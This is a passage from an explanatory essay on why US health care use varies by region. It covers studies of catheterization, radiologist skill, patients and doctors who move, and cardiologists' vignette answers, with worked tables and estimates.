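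A direct comparison of patients who did and did not have the procedure would exaggerate its benefit, since doctors tend to choose healthier patients for it. The two economists therefore compared patients by how far they lived from a hospital that did catheterization. Those who lived relatively close had it more often (48.9% compared with 42.8%), but the two groups were otherwise very similar. From this difference they estimated that intensive treatment raised one-year survival by 25.6 percentage points in regions that used it a lot and by 9.0 points in regions that used it less.

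The gain was almost three times as large in high-use regions, although the estimates are imprecise and the difference is on the edge of statistical significance. It should have been smaller there if those regions were merely treating people past the point of benefit, as the Dartmouth group suspects. The model also passed a test specific to spillovers. A patient was more likely to have catheterization if the region's other patients were well suited to it, even after the researchers accounted for the patient's own condition.

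Overall survival was no better in regions with higher catheterization rates, but this average combined opposite effects. Where the rate was 10 points higher, survival was about 0.5 points higher among the third of patients best suited to the procedure and 0.75 points lower among the third least suited. Equal death rates, such as those the Dartmouth group cites for Boston and New Haven, are therefore weak evidence that extra care does nothing.

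Chandra and Staiger even suggest that there may be too little variation. A doctor choosing a treatment for one patient ignores how that choice affects the skills available to the next, so regions may specialise less than they should. This argument holds only if regions differ because their patients do. Two regions with identical patients could also develop opposite habits by historical accident, and one of them may then be stuck with the worse habit.

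Their data also show a difference that specialisation does not justify. Regions that did more catheterization gave fewer patients beta-blockers, which both groups of patients should get. A hospital's skill at opening arteries explains why it might neglect drug treatment, but the explanation does not help patients who go without the drug. The argument from specialisation is strongest for emergencies, because someone having a heart attack has to accept whatever the local hospital does well, whereas a man with an enlarged prostate has time to find a surgeon, or a doctor who would rather wait.

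### Two radiologists with one aim

Differences in skill can also justify different decisions by doctors in the same place. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2022), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, studied radiologists who decide from chest X-rays whether patients have pneumonia. The data include more than 4 million possible cases, according to SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute. Patients were assigned to radiologists almost at random, so differences in how sick their patients were could not explain why some radiologists diagnosed pneumonia more often than others.

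Researchers usually assume that such differences come from preference, with some doctors more willing than others to risk a false alarm. Comparing missed cases is one way to test this assumption. If two radiologists read X-rays equally well and one diagnoses pneumonia more readily, that one should miss fewer cases. The table shows this with invented figures for 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have pneumonia.

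| Radiologist | Diagnosed | Correctly diagnosed | False alarms | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ames | 120 | 95 | 25 | 5 |
| Bell: as skilled as Ames, with a lower cut-off | 170 | 98 | 72 | 2 |
| Cole: less skilled, with a lower cut-off | 170 | 90 | 80 | 10 |
| Cole, told to match Ames's rate | 120 | 75 | 45 | 25 |

A different cut-off can explain why Bell diagnoses more patients than Ames and misses fewer cases. Cole also diagnoses more patients than Ames but misses twice as many cases, which no cut-off could produce if the two were equally skilled. The real radiologists looked more like Ames and Cole than Ames and Bell. In *Selection with Skills*, a talk on the same project, Chan reported that radiologists with higher diagnosis rates also had higher rates of missed cases among the patients they cleared. Health Imaging, a trade publication, reports that a patient's chance of a missed diagnosis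 ranges from 0.2% to 1.8%, depending on the radiologist's skill.

Cole's low cut-off may nevertheless be right for Cole. Suppose that missing a case is 19 times as bad as a false alarm. A radiologist should then diagnose pneumonia whenever its probability is above 5%, because at 5% the expected harms of the two errors are equal (0.05 × 19 = 0.95 × 1). A skilled reader can put most patients well below or well above 5%, but a poor reader remains unsure about many more and so has to diagnose more. A radiologist who could see nothing in these X-rays would give every patient the average probability of 10% and would have to diagnose all 1,000. All of these radiologists have the same aim and follow the same rule, but they differ in how suspicious an X-ray has to look before they diagnose pneumonia.

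Chan and colleagues estimate that radiologists consider a miss worse than a false alarm, and that less-skilled radiologists rationally use lower cut-offs as a result. They estimate that differences in skill explain 39% of the variation in diagnoses. That leaves about 60% for other causes, including real differences in how bad radiologists consider a miss, so preference still plays a role, though a smaller one. They also find that policies to improve skill do better than uniform guidelines on when to diagnose. The table's last row shows why. If Cole had to match Ames's rate, 35 fewer patients would have a false alarm, but 15 more would go home with undetected pneumonia.

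### Caused by doctors, and still warranted?

Wennberg's definition would count the difference between Ames and Cole as unwarranted, because neither illness nor patients' preferences explain it. The health researchers Mathew Mercuri and Amiram Gafni object that researchers who trace variation to physicians still have to show that it is bad for patients.

Researchers disagree about when variation is justified. Groenewoud, Westert and Boer (2023), in *Understanding regional variation in euthanasia using geomedical frameworks*, summarise the definitions that Mercuri and Gafni collected. Goodman's counts variation as unwarranted if it results from poor quality, inappropriate care or inefficiency. Bojakovski's does so only where there is compelling evidence, or agreement among providers, about the best treatment. Wennberg would call the variation in prostate operations in Maine unwarranted, but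 Bojakovski's definition seems to exclude it, since the surgeons had neither decisive evidence nor agreement. That definition seems too lenient, given how far the rate of surgery fell in Denver and Seattle once patients were better informed.

A study of British clinics for long covid, the symptoms that can persist after a covid infection, illustrates Mercuri and Gafni's point better. In *What is quality in long covid care*, Greenhalgh, Darbyshire and colleagues (2024) worked with 10 clinics and set out to reduce unwarranted variation between them. When progress stalled on some topics, the researchers visited clinics and sat in on 45 team meetings, which discussed 244 patients. The clinics differed in their histories, the services around them and their patients, many of whom had several illnesses at once. The clinics did standardise some of their care, and the researchers could usually explain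 the variation that remained. They warn that publishing a map of variation makes it look like a problem with a simple solution. Still, a clinic's history can explain a practice without justifying it. There were also no large trials of long covid treatments at the time, so the study's lesson applies best to conditions with as little evidence.

Doctors with different skills can be right to treat similar patients differently, even when the difference in skill is itself a failure. Skinner and Staiger (2015), in *Technology Diffusion and Productivity Growth in Health Care*, found that heart attack survival at hospitals slow to adopt new treatments was as much as a decade behind survival at fast-adopting ones. A slow hospital may be right to avoid a procedure it does badly, but its patients would be better off if it learned to do the procedure well. Currie and Macleod (2018) separate skill at performing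 procedures from skill at diagnosis. In their model, better diagnosis benefits all patients, including those who then avoid an intensive procedure they don't need. On this view, some of the variation is a sensible response to avoidable differences in skill, and a rule that forced every doctor to behave alike would leave those differences in place.

### When the skill is imagined

All of these arguments assume that doctors judge their own abilities correctly. Cutler, Skinner and colleagues (2019), in *Physician Beliefs and Patient Preferences*, use a diagram to show what happens when they don't. Imagine 100 patients in a line, with those who would gain most from an operation at the front. For an average surgeon, suppose that:

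months of life gained = 12 − 0.2 × place in line

The 50th patient gains 2 months, the 60th gains nothing, and the 80th loses 4 months because the risks outweigh the benefits. If the operation is worth its cost only when it adds at least 2 months, the surgeon should stop at the 50th patient. In the diagram, this is point A, the optimum, where the falling benefit curve meets the cost line.

Now suppose a better surgeon adds 6 months more for every patient. The 80th patient gains 2 months, so this surgeon should operate on 80 people. This is point C, which corresponds to Chandra and Staiger's intensive regions. The surgeon operates on more people because of greater skill, and the patients benefit.

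At point D, the surgeon also operates on 80 people but is only average. This surgeon expects the 80th patient to gain 2 months, but the patient loses 4. The last 20 patients are all worse off. Cutler and colleagues attribute this account of overconfidence to Comin, Skinner and Staiger (2018). Staiger, one of the two economists behind the heart attack model, has therefore helped develop both explanations.

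The surgeon at D sincerely expects the patient to benefit, unlike one who operates for the money. Cutler and colleagues mention two reasons why such a belief can persist. Researchers have found that doctors and nurses can feel certain about the right treatment for a particular patient even when the profession has no consensus on it. Doctors also get lopsided feedback, because they get the credit if the patient recovers and can say that everything possible was done if the patient doesn't.

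Treatment rates can't distinguish C from D, since both surgeons operate on 80 patients. Chandra and Staiger found that high-use regions give catheterization to less suitable patients, but real skill and overconfidence both predict that. Patient outcomes do distinguish the two. Cutler and colleagues propose checking whether care is better in regions whose doctors favour aggressive treatment. For heart attacks in the 1990s, survival gains were larger in intensive regions, which supports C at least on average, though some doctors there may be at D.

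Overconfidence would have a different effect among the radiologists. A poor reader who believed he was a good one would trust his first impression of a doubtful X-ray, diagnose too few patients and miss more cases, as Cole would at Ames's rate. The finding that less-skilled radiologists use lower cut-offs suggests that many of them have some idea of their limits. Radiologists may learn their limits more easily than surgeons do, since a patient with untreated pneumonia often comes back within days.

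Survival can't provide the same check for prostate or back surgery, where the main aim is to relieve symptoms, and patients can't know how they would have fared without the operation. Asking the surgeons would not help much either, because surgeons at C and D would recommend the operation to the same patients with equal confidence.

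## How much of the difference moves with the patient?

The Dartmouth group and its critics disagree first about how much patients' illness matters. Wennberg thinks it explains little of the difference between regions, while Sheiner's state averages imply that it explains most of the difference in spending. Comparing equally sick people would help settle this, but that is hard to do with Medicare's files, because the only record of how sick someone is comes from the doctors and hospitals that billed for treating them. Where doctors see patients more often and order more tests, they also find and record more disease.

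### Why patients look sicker where doctors do more

In *Geographic Variation in Diagnosis Frequency and Risk of Death Among Medicare Beneficiaries*, Welch, Sharp and colleagues (2011) counted diagnoses of nine serious chronic conditions, such as cancer, heart failure and dementia, among 5.2 million Medicare patients in 2007. Patients had been diagnosed with an average of 0.58 of these conditions in Grand Junction, Colorado, and 1.23 in Miami.

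Death rates among patients with the same number of recorded conditions differed by region, which suggests that a diagnosis does not mean the same thing everywhere. In the fifth of regions with the fewest diagnoses, 51 of every 1,000 patients with one condition died, compared with 38 in the fifth with the most. Among patients with three conditions, the figures were 168 and 137. More intensive care might have saved some patients in the high-diagnosis regions, but then death rates across those regions' whole populations should also have been lower. The trade publication HealthExec quotes the researchers as finding little relationship between a region's diagnosis rate and its overall death rate.

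The invented example below shows how this can happen. The two towns have identical populations with the same illnesses, and half of the 200 people with heart disease have a mild form. Doctors in the first town diagnose only the severe cases.

| | Town with little testing | Town with much testing |
|---|---|---|
| Residents | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Residents with heart disease | 200 | 200 |
| Diagnosed | 100 | 200 |
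| Deaths among the diagnosed | 8 (80 per 1,000) | 10 (50 per 1,000) |
| Deaths among everyone else | 12 (13.3 per 1,000) | 10 (12.5 per 1,000) |
| All deaths | 20 | 20 |

Death rates are lower in the second town among both the diagnosed and the undiagnosed, although its people are no healthier than those in the first. A researcher who adjusts for recorded illness would also conclude that the second town is twice as sick, and would attribute any extra care its doctors gave to that illness.

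Doctors could also record more diagnoses without testing more. Don McCanne blames billing in *Lowering mortality by adding more diagnoses (a game)*, a commentary for PNHP, a doctors' group that campaigns for national health insurance. More diagnoses can bring higher payments, and they make the results of treatment look better. Whether doctors test more or just record more, the number of diagnoses depends partly on them.

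Song, Skinner and colleagues (2010), in *Regional Variations in Diagnostic Practices*, showed this more directly by following 51,914 Medicare patients who moved once between 2001 and 2003. They sorted the 306 HRRs into fifths by intensity, measured as Medicare spending on people in their last six months of life. People who left the same fifth had mostly similar numbers of diagnoses and tests before they moved, whether they were heading for a more or a less intensive region, but the numbers diverged afterwards. Among people from the least intensive fifth, the average number of diagnoses rose by 62% for those who moved within that fifth and by 101% for those who moved to a more intensive region. Ageing would explain some increase in both groups, but it can't account for the difference between them.

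Medicare calculates a risk score from patients' diagnoses and uses it to adjust payments to private health plans for how sick their members are. Each step up to a more intensive fifth of regions raised a mover's score by an additional 5.9%. By the end of the study, people who had moved to the most intensive fifth had scores 19% higher than those who had moved to the least intensive. Song and colleagues calculate that this difference would make a region's adjusted death rate look 15% lower than it was.

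Wennberg worked on both of these studies, and the Dartmouth group had an interest in showing that adjustments for illness go too far. But economists outside the group reached a similar result. Finkelstein, Gentzkow and Williams (2016), in *Sources of Geographic Variation in Health Care*, tracked the same kind of health measures as patients moved between regions. In their online appendix, they estimate that 50% to 60% of the regional difference in measured health is measurement error that depends on the place. Recorded illness rose at once when people moved to regions where doctors recorded more, and fell just as much when people moved the other way. If doctors in the intensive regions were mainly discovering hidden disease, patients who left would have kept their diagnoses, and recorded illness should have fallen less than it rose. The symmetry suggests that much of the difference lies in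 what gets recorded on bills.

The remaining 40% to 50% of the difference in measured health appears to be real. Researchers would therefore miss true differences in illness if they ignored diagnoses, but would count some of the doctors' own behaviour as illness if they took diagnoses at face value.

### Following people who move

People who move keep their illnesses and wishes but get new doctors and hospitals. Finkelstein and colleagues used this to separate the effects of patients from those of places without measuring anyone's health. They started with a random 20% sample of Medicare patients from 1998 to 2008, about 13 million people. Their final sample had 2.5 million patients aged 65 and over, of whom about 500,000 had moved from one HRR to another exactly once, by an average of 588 miles.

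For each patient and year, they added up hospital, outpatient and doctors' care and removed differences in Medicare's local prices. They then assumed that the amount of care follows this equation:

log(careᵢⱼₜ) = αᵢ + γⱼ + τₜ + xᵢₜβ + εᵢⱼₜ

The letters *i*, *j* and *t* stand for the patient, the region and the year. The patient effect αᵢ covers everything about a patient that stays the same over time, such as long-term illness and attitudes to treatment. The place effect γⱼ is what living in region *j* adds for any patient, and the year effect τₜ captures national changes. The controls xᵢₜ are the patient's age band and, for people who move, the number of years before or after the move. The last term is random variation.

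Because the equation uses logarithms, patient and place effects multiply each other in dollars. In the three economists' example, some places spend $5,000 a year on each chronic condition and others spend $10,000. A patient with one condition would cost $5,000 more in the expensive places, and a patient with two would cost $10,000 more. Moving therefore changes spending by more dollars for sick people than for healthy people.

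If nobody moved, the equation would be useless for this purpose. Miami's patients would always appear with Miami's doctors, and researchers could not tell whether a high rate of care came from αᵢ or γⱼ. In 2010 Medicare spent $14,423 on the average enrollee in Miami and $7,819 in Minneapolis, with age, sex and race taken into account. Imagine a typical Miami patient who moves to Minneapolis:

- If the whole gap comes from the places, the patient's care should fall to $7,819, the level of the new neighbours.
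- If the whole gap comes from the patients, it should stay at $14,423.
- If 70% comes from the places, it should fall to 14,423 × (7,819 ÷ 14,423)^0.7, or about $9,400.

Finkelstein and colleagues estimate that place accounts for 70% of the difference between these two cities and patients for 30%. The dollar figures are only an illustration, since they still include price differences, and an estimate for a single pair of cities has a wide margin of error.

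Moving may itself change how much care people get, for example because a new doctor wants to run basic tests. The researchers can remove this effect because people move in both directions. Suppose the log of care falls by 0.42 when people move from Miami to Minneapolis and rises by 0.52 when people move from Minneapolis to Miami. The average size of the two changes, (0.52 + 0.42) ÷ 2 = 0.47, is the gap between the places. The remaining 0.05 is the increase in care from moving itself, in either direction.

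The design assumes that if movers' health worsens around the time they move, the worsening does not depend on the kinds of region they leave and enter. Movers can still be sicker than people who stay. Suppose that people who had just had a stroke tended to move to high-use regions, while healthy retirees tended to move to low-use ones. Care would then change at the move because of illness, and the researchers would wrongly attribute that change to the place.

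They can't rule this out, but they looked for signs of it. A gradual decline in health would cause care to rise before the move, and they found only a small rise. A sudden illness would cause a spike in care just after the move that then faded, and they found none. In a separate national survey, 31% of the older people who gave a reason for moving wanted to be near their children, and 13% mentioned health problems or services.

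### About half, and less in dollars

Within a year of moving, the average patient's use of care had shifted by about half of the difference between the old region and the new one, and it then stayed almost level for up to nine years. The shift was about the same size for moves to higher-use and lower-use regions. In the three economists' full equation, patients accounted for 47% of the difference between regions with above-median and below-median use, and places accounted for 53%. The patient share was 41% between the top and bottom quarters of regions, and 39% between the top and bottom tenths.

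These results count against the strong versions of both views. Movers' care would have shifted nearly all the way to the level of their new area if illness and preferences explained as little as the Dartmouth group says, and would hardly have changed if they explained as much as Sheiner's regression suggests.

The estimate that patients account for half of the difference is based on the logarithm of care use, which gives a lot of weight to people who use little care. But Medicare spends most of its money on a minority of very sick patients. When Finkelstein and colleagues translated their estimates into dollars, giving every region the same patients reduced the differences between regions by 27%, and giving every region the same place effect reduced them by 72%. Estimating the equation in dollars from the start gave a patient share of 23%. For Medicare's budget, the patients' share may therefore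 be closer to a quarter than a half.

The share also depends heavily on the type of care.

| Type of care | Share of the regional difference due to patients |
|---|---|
| Any emergency room visit | 71% |
| Preventive care, such as flu shots and eye tests | 61% |
| Any visit to a primary care doctor | 45% |
| Any hospital stay | 41% |
| Any visit to a specialist | 32% |
| Amount of hospital care | 24% |
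| Imaging tests | 14% |
| Diagnostic tests | 9% |

The pattern makes sense because patients usually decide for themselves whether to go to an emergency room, while doctors decide which tests to order. It also helps explain why recorded illness changes so quickly when people move, since tests lead to diagnoses and the number of tests depends almost entirely on the place. The researchers did not report a share for operations such as knee replacement or back surgery, which is a serious gap here because differences in opinion are most likely to show in discretionary surgery.

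Patients might also keep habits they formed under their old doctors. Someone used to seeing a cardiologist every three months in Miami could ask for the same in Minneapolis, and this would appear in the equation as a patient effect. Most models of habit predict a slow adjustment to the new region, but movers' care stayed flat after the first year. Habits formed over decades before retirement could still be part of the patient share, because the data begin at 65.

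Illness accounts for only some of the patient share. Finkelstein and colleagues applied the same equation to diagnoses instead of care, then removed the part of the usual health measures that changed with the place. Before this correction, differences in health appeared to explain between 44% and 79% of the gap between high-use and low-use regions, depending on the measure. Afterwards the range was 22% to 37%, and their overall estimate is about a quarter. This is a correlation, so it shows only what illness might explain. The rest of the patient share could be preferences or illness that diagnoses don't capture, and the researchers couldn't separate the two.

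### What is in a place

The other half of the difference, the place effect, reflects more than doctors' opinions. In the economists' model, a doctor weighs how much good more care would do the patient against the burden on the doctor of providing it. The place effect combines both, so it includes beliefs about good treatment but also skill, fear of lawsuits, spare beds, pressure from hospital owners and the value of the doctor's time. It also includes the influence of the patient's new neighbours, if people in the area urge each other to see specialists.

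A patient who moves to a region with more cardiologists will probably have more appointments, so the estimated place effect can be large even when doctors agree on standards.

Finkelstein and colleagues compared place effects with other regional features in the 96 HRRs that had survey data on doctors' and patients' attitudes. Place effects were higher in regions with more hospital beds per person, in regions with fewer non-profit hospitals, and in regions where more cardiologists recommended aggressive care for hypothetical patients. The last two associations held up when the researchers considered all the features together. Doctors' opinions are therefore probably part of the place effect, though a comparison of 96 regions can't show how large a part.

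Place effects were also higher where patients were sicker, as Chandra and Staiger's model predicts. Doctors' adaptation to sicker patients appears as an effect of illness in state averages but as an effect of place in a study of movers. This may explain some of the difference between Sheiner's result and the movers' result.

### Doctors who move

Doctors move too, which can help separate their influence on treatment from that of the rest of the region. Molitor (2018), in *The Evolution of Physician Practice Styles*, followed cardiologists who changed region. Those who started in the same region practised similarly before they left, even if they were moving to very different places. In the first year after the move, their treatment rates changed by 0.6 to 0.8 percentage points for every point of difference between the two regions, and did not change further after that.

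Molitor concludes that the environment explains 60% to 80% of the regional differences in cardiologists' behaviour. If cardiologists in one region do a procedure on 30% of suitable patients and those in another on 50%, a cardiologist who moves from the first region to the second would go from about 30% to between 42% and 46% within a year and stay there.

Cardiologists may have weak opinions and simply adopt those of their new colleagues, but a cardiologist's rate can also change while the opinion stays the same. A doctor who always believed that a patient should have a procedure within a day may finally work at a hospital that can do it. The speed of the change fits this explanation, because the new hospital's laboratory is available from the first day, whereas most people take time to change their minds. However, cardiologists who quickly changed their practice to fit in would produce the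 same data. If these cardiologists had written down their criteria for good care before and after the move, the two lists might be very different or nearly identical.

Badinski, Finkelstein and colleagues (2024), in *Geographic Variation in Healthcare Utilization*, extended the method to doctors in all specialties. They used a 20% sample of Medicare patients from 1998 to 2013 and followed moves by both patients and doctors. In their model, a patient first decides whether to seek care, which depends on health and preferences but also on things like waiting times and the distance to a hospital. The patient then sees a particular doctor, and the amount of care depends on the patient, the doctor and the surroundings. The researchers credit an office visit to the doctor who held it, and a test or procedure to the doctor who ordered it.

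When doctors moved, the amount of care they gave per patient shifted by only about 40% of the difference between the old region and the new one. So a typical doctor seems to keep most of their style after moving, unlike Molitor's cardiologists. The two findings are compatible, because Badinski and colleagues also found that doctors explained little of the regional difference in cardiology. They suggest that cardiologists depend unusually heavily on equipment, such as catheterization facilities.

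Across all specialties, they attribute at least a third of the difference between high-use and low-use regions to doctors. Less than 15% comes from the practice environment, which includes hospital capacity, ownership and local competition. About 6% comes from which patients end up with which doctors. Roughly half comes from the patients, as in the earlier study.

Only part of the doctors' third reflects differences in style. Two-fifths of it exists because some regions have more specialists and fewer primary care doctors, and specialists do more. The other three-fifths, or about 20% of the whole regional difference, comes from doctors in the same specialty treating similar patients more or less intensively. Of the shares in these studies, this 20% comes closest to measuring how much standards differ.

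This effect is modest in practice. In Finkelstein and colleagues' data, the regional gap in the log of care was 0.283, so a typical patient in a high-use region got about 33% more care than one in a low-use region. If same-specialty style accounts for a fifth of a gap that size, it would by itself produce a difference of only about 6%.

That figure could overstate disagreement, because doctors' styles also reflect skill and, as the radiologists showed, people with the same aim can reasonably act differently if their skills differ. It could also understate disagreement, because Badinski and colleagues deliberately made the cautious assumption that a doctor has no effect on how many other doctors a patient sees. A general practitioner who refers everyone to specialists therefore adds to the environment's share rather than the doctors'. In the Dutch study of varicose veins, most of the variation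 arose at referral.

Regional averages also hide disagreement among doctors in the same region. Suppose that in each of two regions, half the surgeons favour early prostate surgery and half prefer to wait. These surgeons disagree as sharply as those in Maine did, but the two regions have the same average. A fifth of the regional difference is therefore a poor guide to how far two doctors picked at random would differ.

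### Whether either share is justified

The method does not show that the patients' half of the difference is justified or that the places' half is waste. Finkelstein and colleagues say that their results don't permit strong conclusions about efficiency. In their model, the patient share is efficient only if patients know what they want and are right about what treatment will do for them. The men with enlarged prostates in Denver and Seattle had much less surgery once they had better information. Before that, a mistaken wish for surgery would have moved with them to any city, and a study of movers would have counted it as a patient effect.

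The share of the difference due to place can also come from real local skill or from doctors' overconfidence, and both would produce the same jump in care when a patient moved to the area.

The estimates also describe a hypothetical case in which patients change places at random while doctors and hospitals stay as they are. In reality, hospitals would adapt to their new patients over the years. The regions might then become more alike than the 47% implies, since some of today's place effect may have begun as a response to sicker patients.

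Researchers need to know patients' outcomes to judge whether the additional care is worthwhile. Song and colleagues found that people who moved to more intensive regions had the same risk of dying within a year of the move as people who moved to less intensive ones, after adjustment for age, sex and race, and that the more intensive regions had no survival advantage after three years. They caution that this does not show that more testing has no benefit. The average could also hide opposite effects on different patients, as it did for heart attacks. *Go your own way?* adapts Molitor's design to the coronary catheterizations done in Swedish hospitals from 2004 to 2015. It aims to relate doctors' habits to their patients' outcomes, which is closer to the evidence needed.

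## What doctors recommend for the same patient

Studies of people who move can show how much of the regional difference in care comes from doctors, but not what the doctors think. Researchers can learn that more directly by giving many doctors the same written case, called a vignette, and asking what they would do. Because the illness is the same, differences in the answers must come from the doctors, including how they read the case. Cutler and colleagues analysed a national survey of this kind from the mid-2000s, along with a second survey that asked Medicare patients what care they would want.

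### Three patients on paper

The survey team chose doctors at random from professional registers and mailed each a questionnaire with $20. Of 999 cardiologists, 598 gave complete answers, as did 967 of 1,333 primary care physicians. The team also surveyed 4,000 people on Medicare aged 65 and over, and 2,882 replied.

The doctors' questionnaire described three patients. Patient A has a stable condition controlled with drugs. The condition is angina (chest pain caused by narrowed heart arteries) in the cardiologists' version and high blood pressure in the primary care version. The doctors had to say how many months they would wait before the next routine visit.

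Patients B and C have the most severe class of heart failure, with symptoms even at rest. Both take all the drugs that could help. Patient B is 75. A stent, a small tube that holds an artery open, has not relieved his symptoms, and he has short bursts of abnormal heart rhythm that he doesn't notice. Patient C is 85, is not a candidate for a procedure to reopen his arteries, and feels somewhat better with more oxygen. As many as half of such patients die within a year.

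The questionnaire listed several options for each of these two patients, though only cardiologists were asked about Patient B. Intensive options included implanting a defibrillator (a device that shocks the heart back into rhythm) and admitting the patient to intensive care. Milder ones included sending Patient C home with more oxygen and with drugs that clear excess fluid. Doctors could also choose to discuss palliative care, which aims at comfort. Doctors rated each option separately, from "never" to "always/almost always", so they could recommend both a device and a discussion of palliative care.

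### How far the answers spread

Doctors' recommended follow-up intervals for Patient A ranged from 1 to 24 months. The 2005 guideline of the American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association, which cardiologists then treated as the standard reference, recommended a visit every 4 to 12 months. In the main sample, 21% of cardiologists would see the patient more often than that, and 1.4% less often. The other 77% followed the guideline, but a cardiologist who sees Patient A every 4 months uses three times as many appointments as one who sees him once a year. Primary care physicians had a narrower target of 3 to 6 months for high blood pressure. Only 4.4% would see the patient more often, and 8.8% would wait longer.

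The guideline also recommended discussing palliative care with heart failure patients near the end of life. This advice applies regardless of the patient's preferences, because doctors learn those preferences through the discussion. Yet only 29% of cardiologists would usually have this discussion with Patient B. For Patient C, 44% of cardiologists and 47% of primary care physicians would.

The table gives the cardiologists' answers. The last column is the chance that two cardiologists picked at random would give different answers, calculated as 2 × share × (1 − share).

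| Option | Cardiologists who would recommend it at least "most of the time" | 2005 guideline, as Cutler and colleagues read it | Chance that two cardiologists differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient B: discuss palliative care | 29% | Advised | 41% |
| Patient B: defibrillator | 62% | Not appropriate | 47% |
| Patient B: pacemaker | 45% | Not appropriate | 50% |
| Patient C: discuss palliative care | 44% | Advised | 49% |
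| Patient C: intensive care | 18% | Not appropriate | 30% |
| Patient C: pacemaker | 14% | Not appropriate | 24% |
| Patient C: catheter in the artery to the lungs | 2% | Not appropriate | 4% |

A further 28% would at least sometimes repeat Patient B's angiography, although a stent had already failed to help him.

The measure splits a five-point scale in two, so two randomly chosen answers would differ at most half the time. Cardiologists were therefore close to maximum disagreement on four of the seven options. The split is crude because a cardiologist who would recommend a pacemaker "some of the time" counts as disagreeing with one who would do so "most of the time", though they may treat most patients alike.

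Doctors can agree with each other and still go against the guideline. Most cardiologists would have given Patient B a defibrillator, which the guideline explicitly advised against for heart failure this severe. The chance that two randomly chosen cardiologists would both recommend it was 38%, and a study of practice variation would count such a pair as agreeing. Wennberg's argument by elimination assumes that doctors who can read the same science have no scientific reason to differ. The defibrillator answers suggest that reading the same guideline is not enough to make doctors agree, whether because many had not absorbed it or because they thought it did not fit this patient.

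### Cowboys and comforters

Cutler and colleagues sorted the doctors into types by their answers on Patients B and C. A "cowboy" cardiologist would usually recommend at least one of the intensive options for both patients, and a "comforter" would usually discuss palliative care with both. They classified primary care physicians by their answers on Patient C alone.

In the main sample, 24% of doctors were cowboys and 37% were comforters. The cowboy share is fairly low because cardiologists counted as cowboys only if they chose intensive care for both patients. If the classification had depended on Patient B alone, the share would have been at least 62%. When the researchers applied the same test to both kinds of doctor, using only Patient C, specialty made little difference. On that test, 28% of cardiologists and 23% of primary care physicians would usually recommend an intensive option.

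The researchers describe cowboys as unlikely to be comforters, but their counts support this only for primary care physicians, among whom 36% of cowboys and 46% of other doctors were comforters. Among cardiologists, 33 of the 108 cowboys (31%) were comforters, compared with 80 of the other 307 (26%). Of the 985 doctors in the main sample, 8% were both and 47% were neither. A cardiologist who talks frankly about dying may still favour a device, so one label cannot summarise a doctor's standards even for two patients with the same disease.

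### From opinions to spending

The researchers then compared the survey answers with Medicare spending. They could not match doctors to their own patients, so they used averages for the 74 hospital referral regions with at least three cardiologists, one primary care physician and three patients in the surveys. These regions cover about half of the Medicare population. The main outcome was spending in the last two years of life on people with fatal illnesses, which averaged about $55,000 per person.

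The shares of cowboys and comforters accounted for 36% of the regional differences in this spending. Adding the shares of doctors who would see Patient A too often or too seldom raised that to 62%. A region with 15 percentage points more cowboys spent about 12% more, and one with 12 points more doctors who would see Patient A too often spent about 13% more. Check-up fees are too small to explain that 13%. The researchers think that frequent visits lead to more tests, which lead to more treatment.

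*Discretionary decision making by primary care physicians* (2008), by Brenda Sirovich and colleagues, had found the same tendency by comparing regions with different levels of spending. Primary care physicians in high-spending regions had patients return more often and were more likely to recommend discretionary treatments and screening tests of unproven benefit. The study used the same surveys, so it is not independent confirmation.

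Patients' preferences explained much less of the regional differences in end-of-life spending than doctors' answers did. Among patients in the main sample, 73% said they would want a heart test and 56% would want to see a cardiologist, even if their doctor thought it unnecessary. Only 8% had aggressive preferences for care at the end of life, such as going on a respirator to gain a week or a month, while 48% would want drugs for comfort even if these shortened their lives. The regions differed on all four measures by more than chance would produce. Patients' preferences alone accounted for 20% of the differences in spending, and adding them to the doctors' answers raised the share explained only from 62% to 66%.

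This evidence fills part of the gap that Medicare's files leave in the Dartmouth group's argument, but only for heart tests and care near death. None of the three vignettes concerned prostate, back or joint surgery. The patient survey asked healthy people to imagine dying, though results were similar among those aged 80 and over. The researchers concede that they probably measured patients' preferences less accurately than doctors' beliefs, which would make those preferences look less important than they are.

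From these results they estimated how much Medicare would save if there were no cowboys, every doctor were a comforter, and every doctor followed the guidelines on visits. End-of-life spending in the regions they studied would fall by 35%, spending after heart attacks by 12%, and total spending by up to 12%. They describe the calculation as conjectural. The first figure follows roughly from their regression:

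log(end-of-life spending) = constant + 0.68 × cowboys − 0.20 × comforters + 1.06 × high-frequency doctors − 0.31 × low-frequency doctors

In the average region, these four shares are 24%, 37%, 12% and 6%. Changing them to 0%, 100%, 0% and 0% lowers the logarithm of spending by about 0.40, which means spending falls by about a third. Few if any regions come close to those extremes, so the estimate depends on the linear relationship holding well outside the data. It also depends on the whole association being causal, although regions with many cowboys may have other features that raise spending.

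The researchers' estimate of a 12% fall in total spending is less secure. The coefficients for total spending are of similar size, and the same arithmetic would give a fall of nearly 40%. An earlier version of the study, with 64 regions, estimated savings of 36% for end-of-life care and 17% overall, according to *Regional Variation in Health Care* (2014), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research.

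Cutler and colleagues tested whether higher spending in cowboy regions bought better care, as it could under Chandra and Staiger's model of specialisation if cowboys were more skilled. They looked at 560,392 heart attack patients in 137 regions between 2007 and 2010. Medicare spent an average of $45,827 on each in the following year. The estimates imply that a region made up entirely of cowboys would spend $7,644 more per patient than one with none, and a region made up entirely of high-frequency doctors would spend $16,560 more than one with none. Neither kind of region had better one-year survival. Regions with many high-frequency doctors also put in fewer stents on the day of the heart attack, when stents do the most good. Of 17 other measures of hospital quality, only two were related to the share of cowboys, and both were worse where cowboys were more common.

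The evidence therefore points more to mistaken belief than to superior skill among these doctors. That conclusion follows partly from the design of the vignettes, because the researchers defined cowboys by their preference for treatments that the guideline rejected.

### What kind of doctor gives which answer

Doctors with the same beliefs might still give different answers because of money or workload. Cutler and colleagues therefore tried to predict each doctor's type from personal details, practice setting and sources of payment.

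Compared with doctors who worked alone or with one partner, doctors in group practices were about 10 percentage points less likely to be cowboys, and those in hospital-based practices or prepaid health plans were 17 points less likely. A doctor 20 years older than a colleague was about 6 points more likely to be one. Doctors with more Medicaid patients were also somewhat more likely to be cowboys, which is surprising if fees drive intensive treatment, since Medicaid generally pays less.

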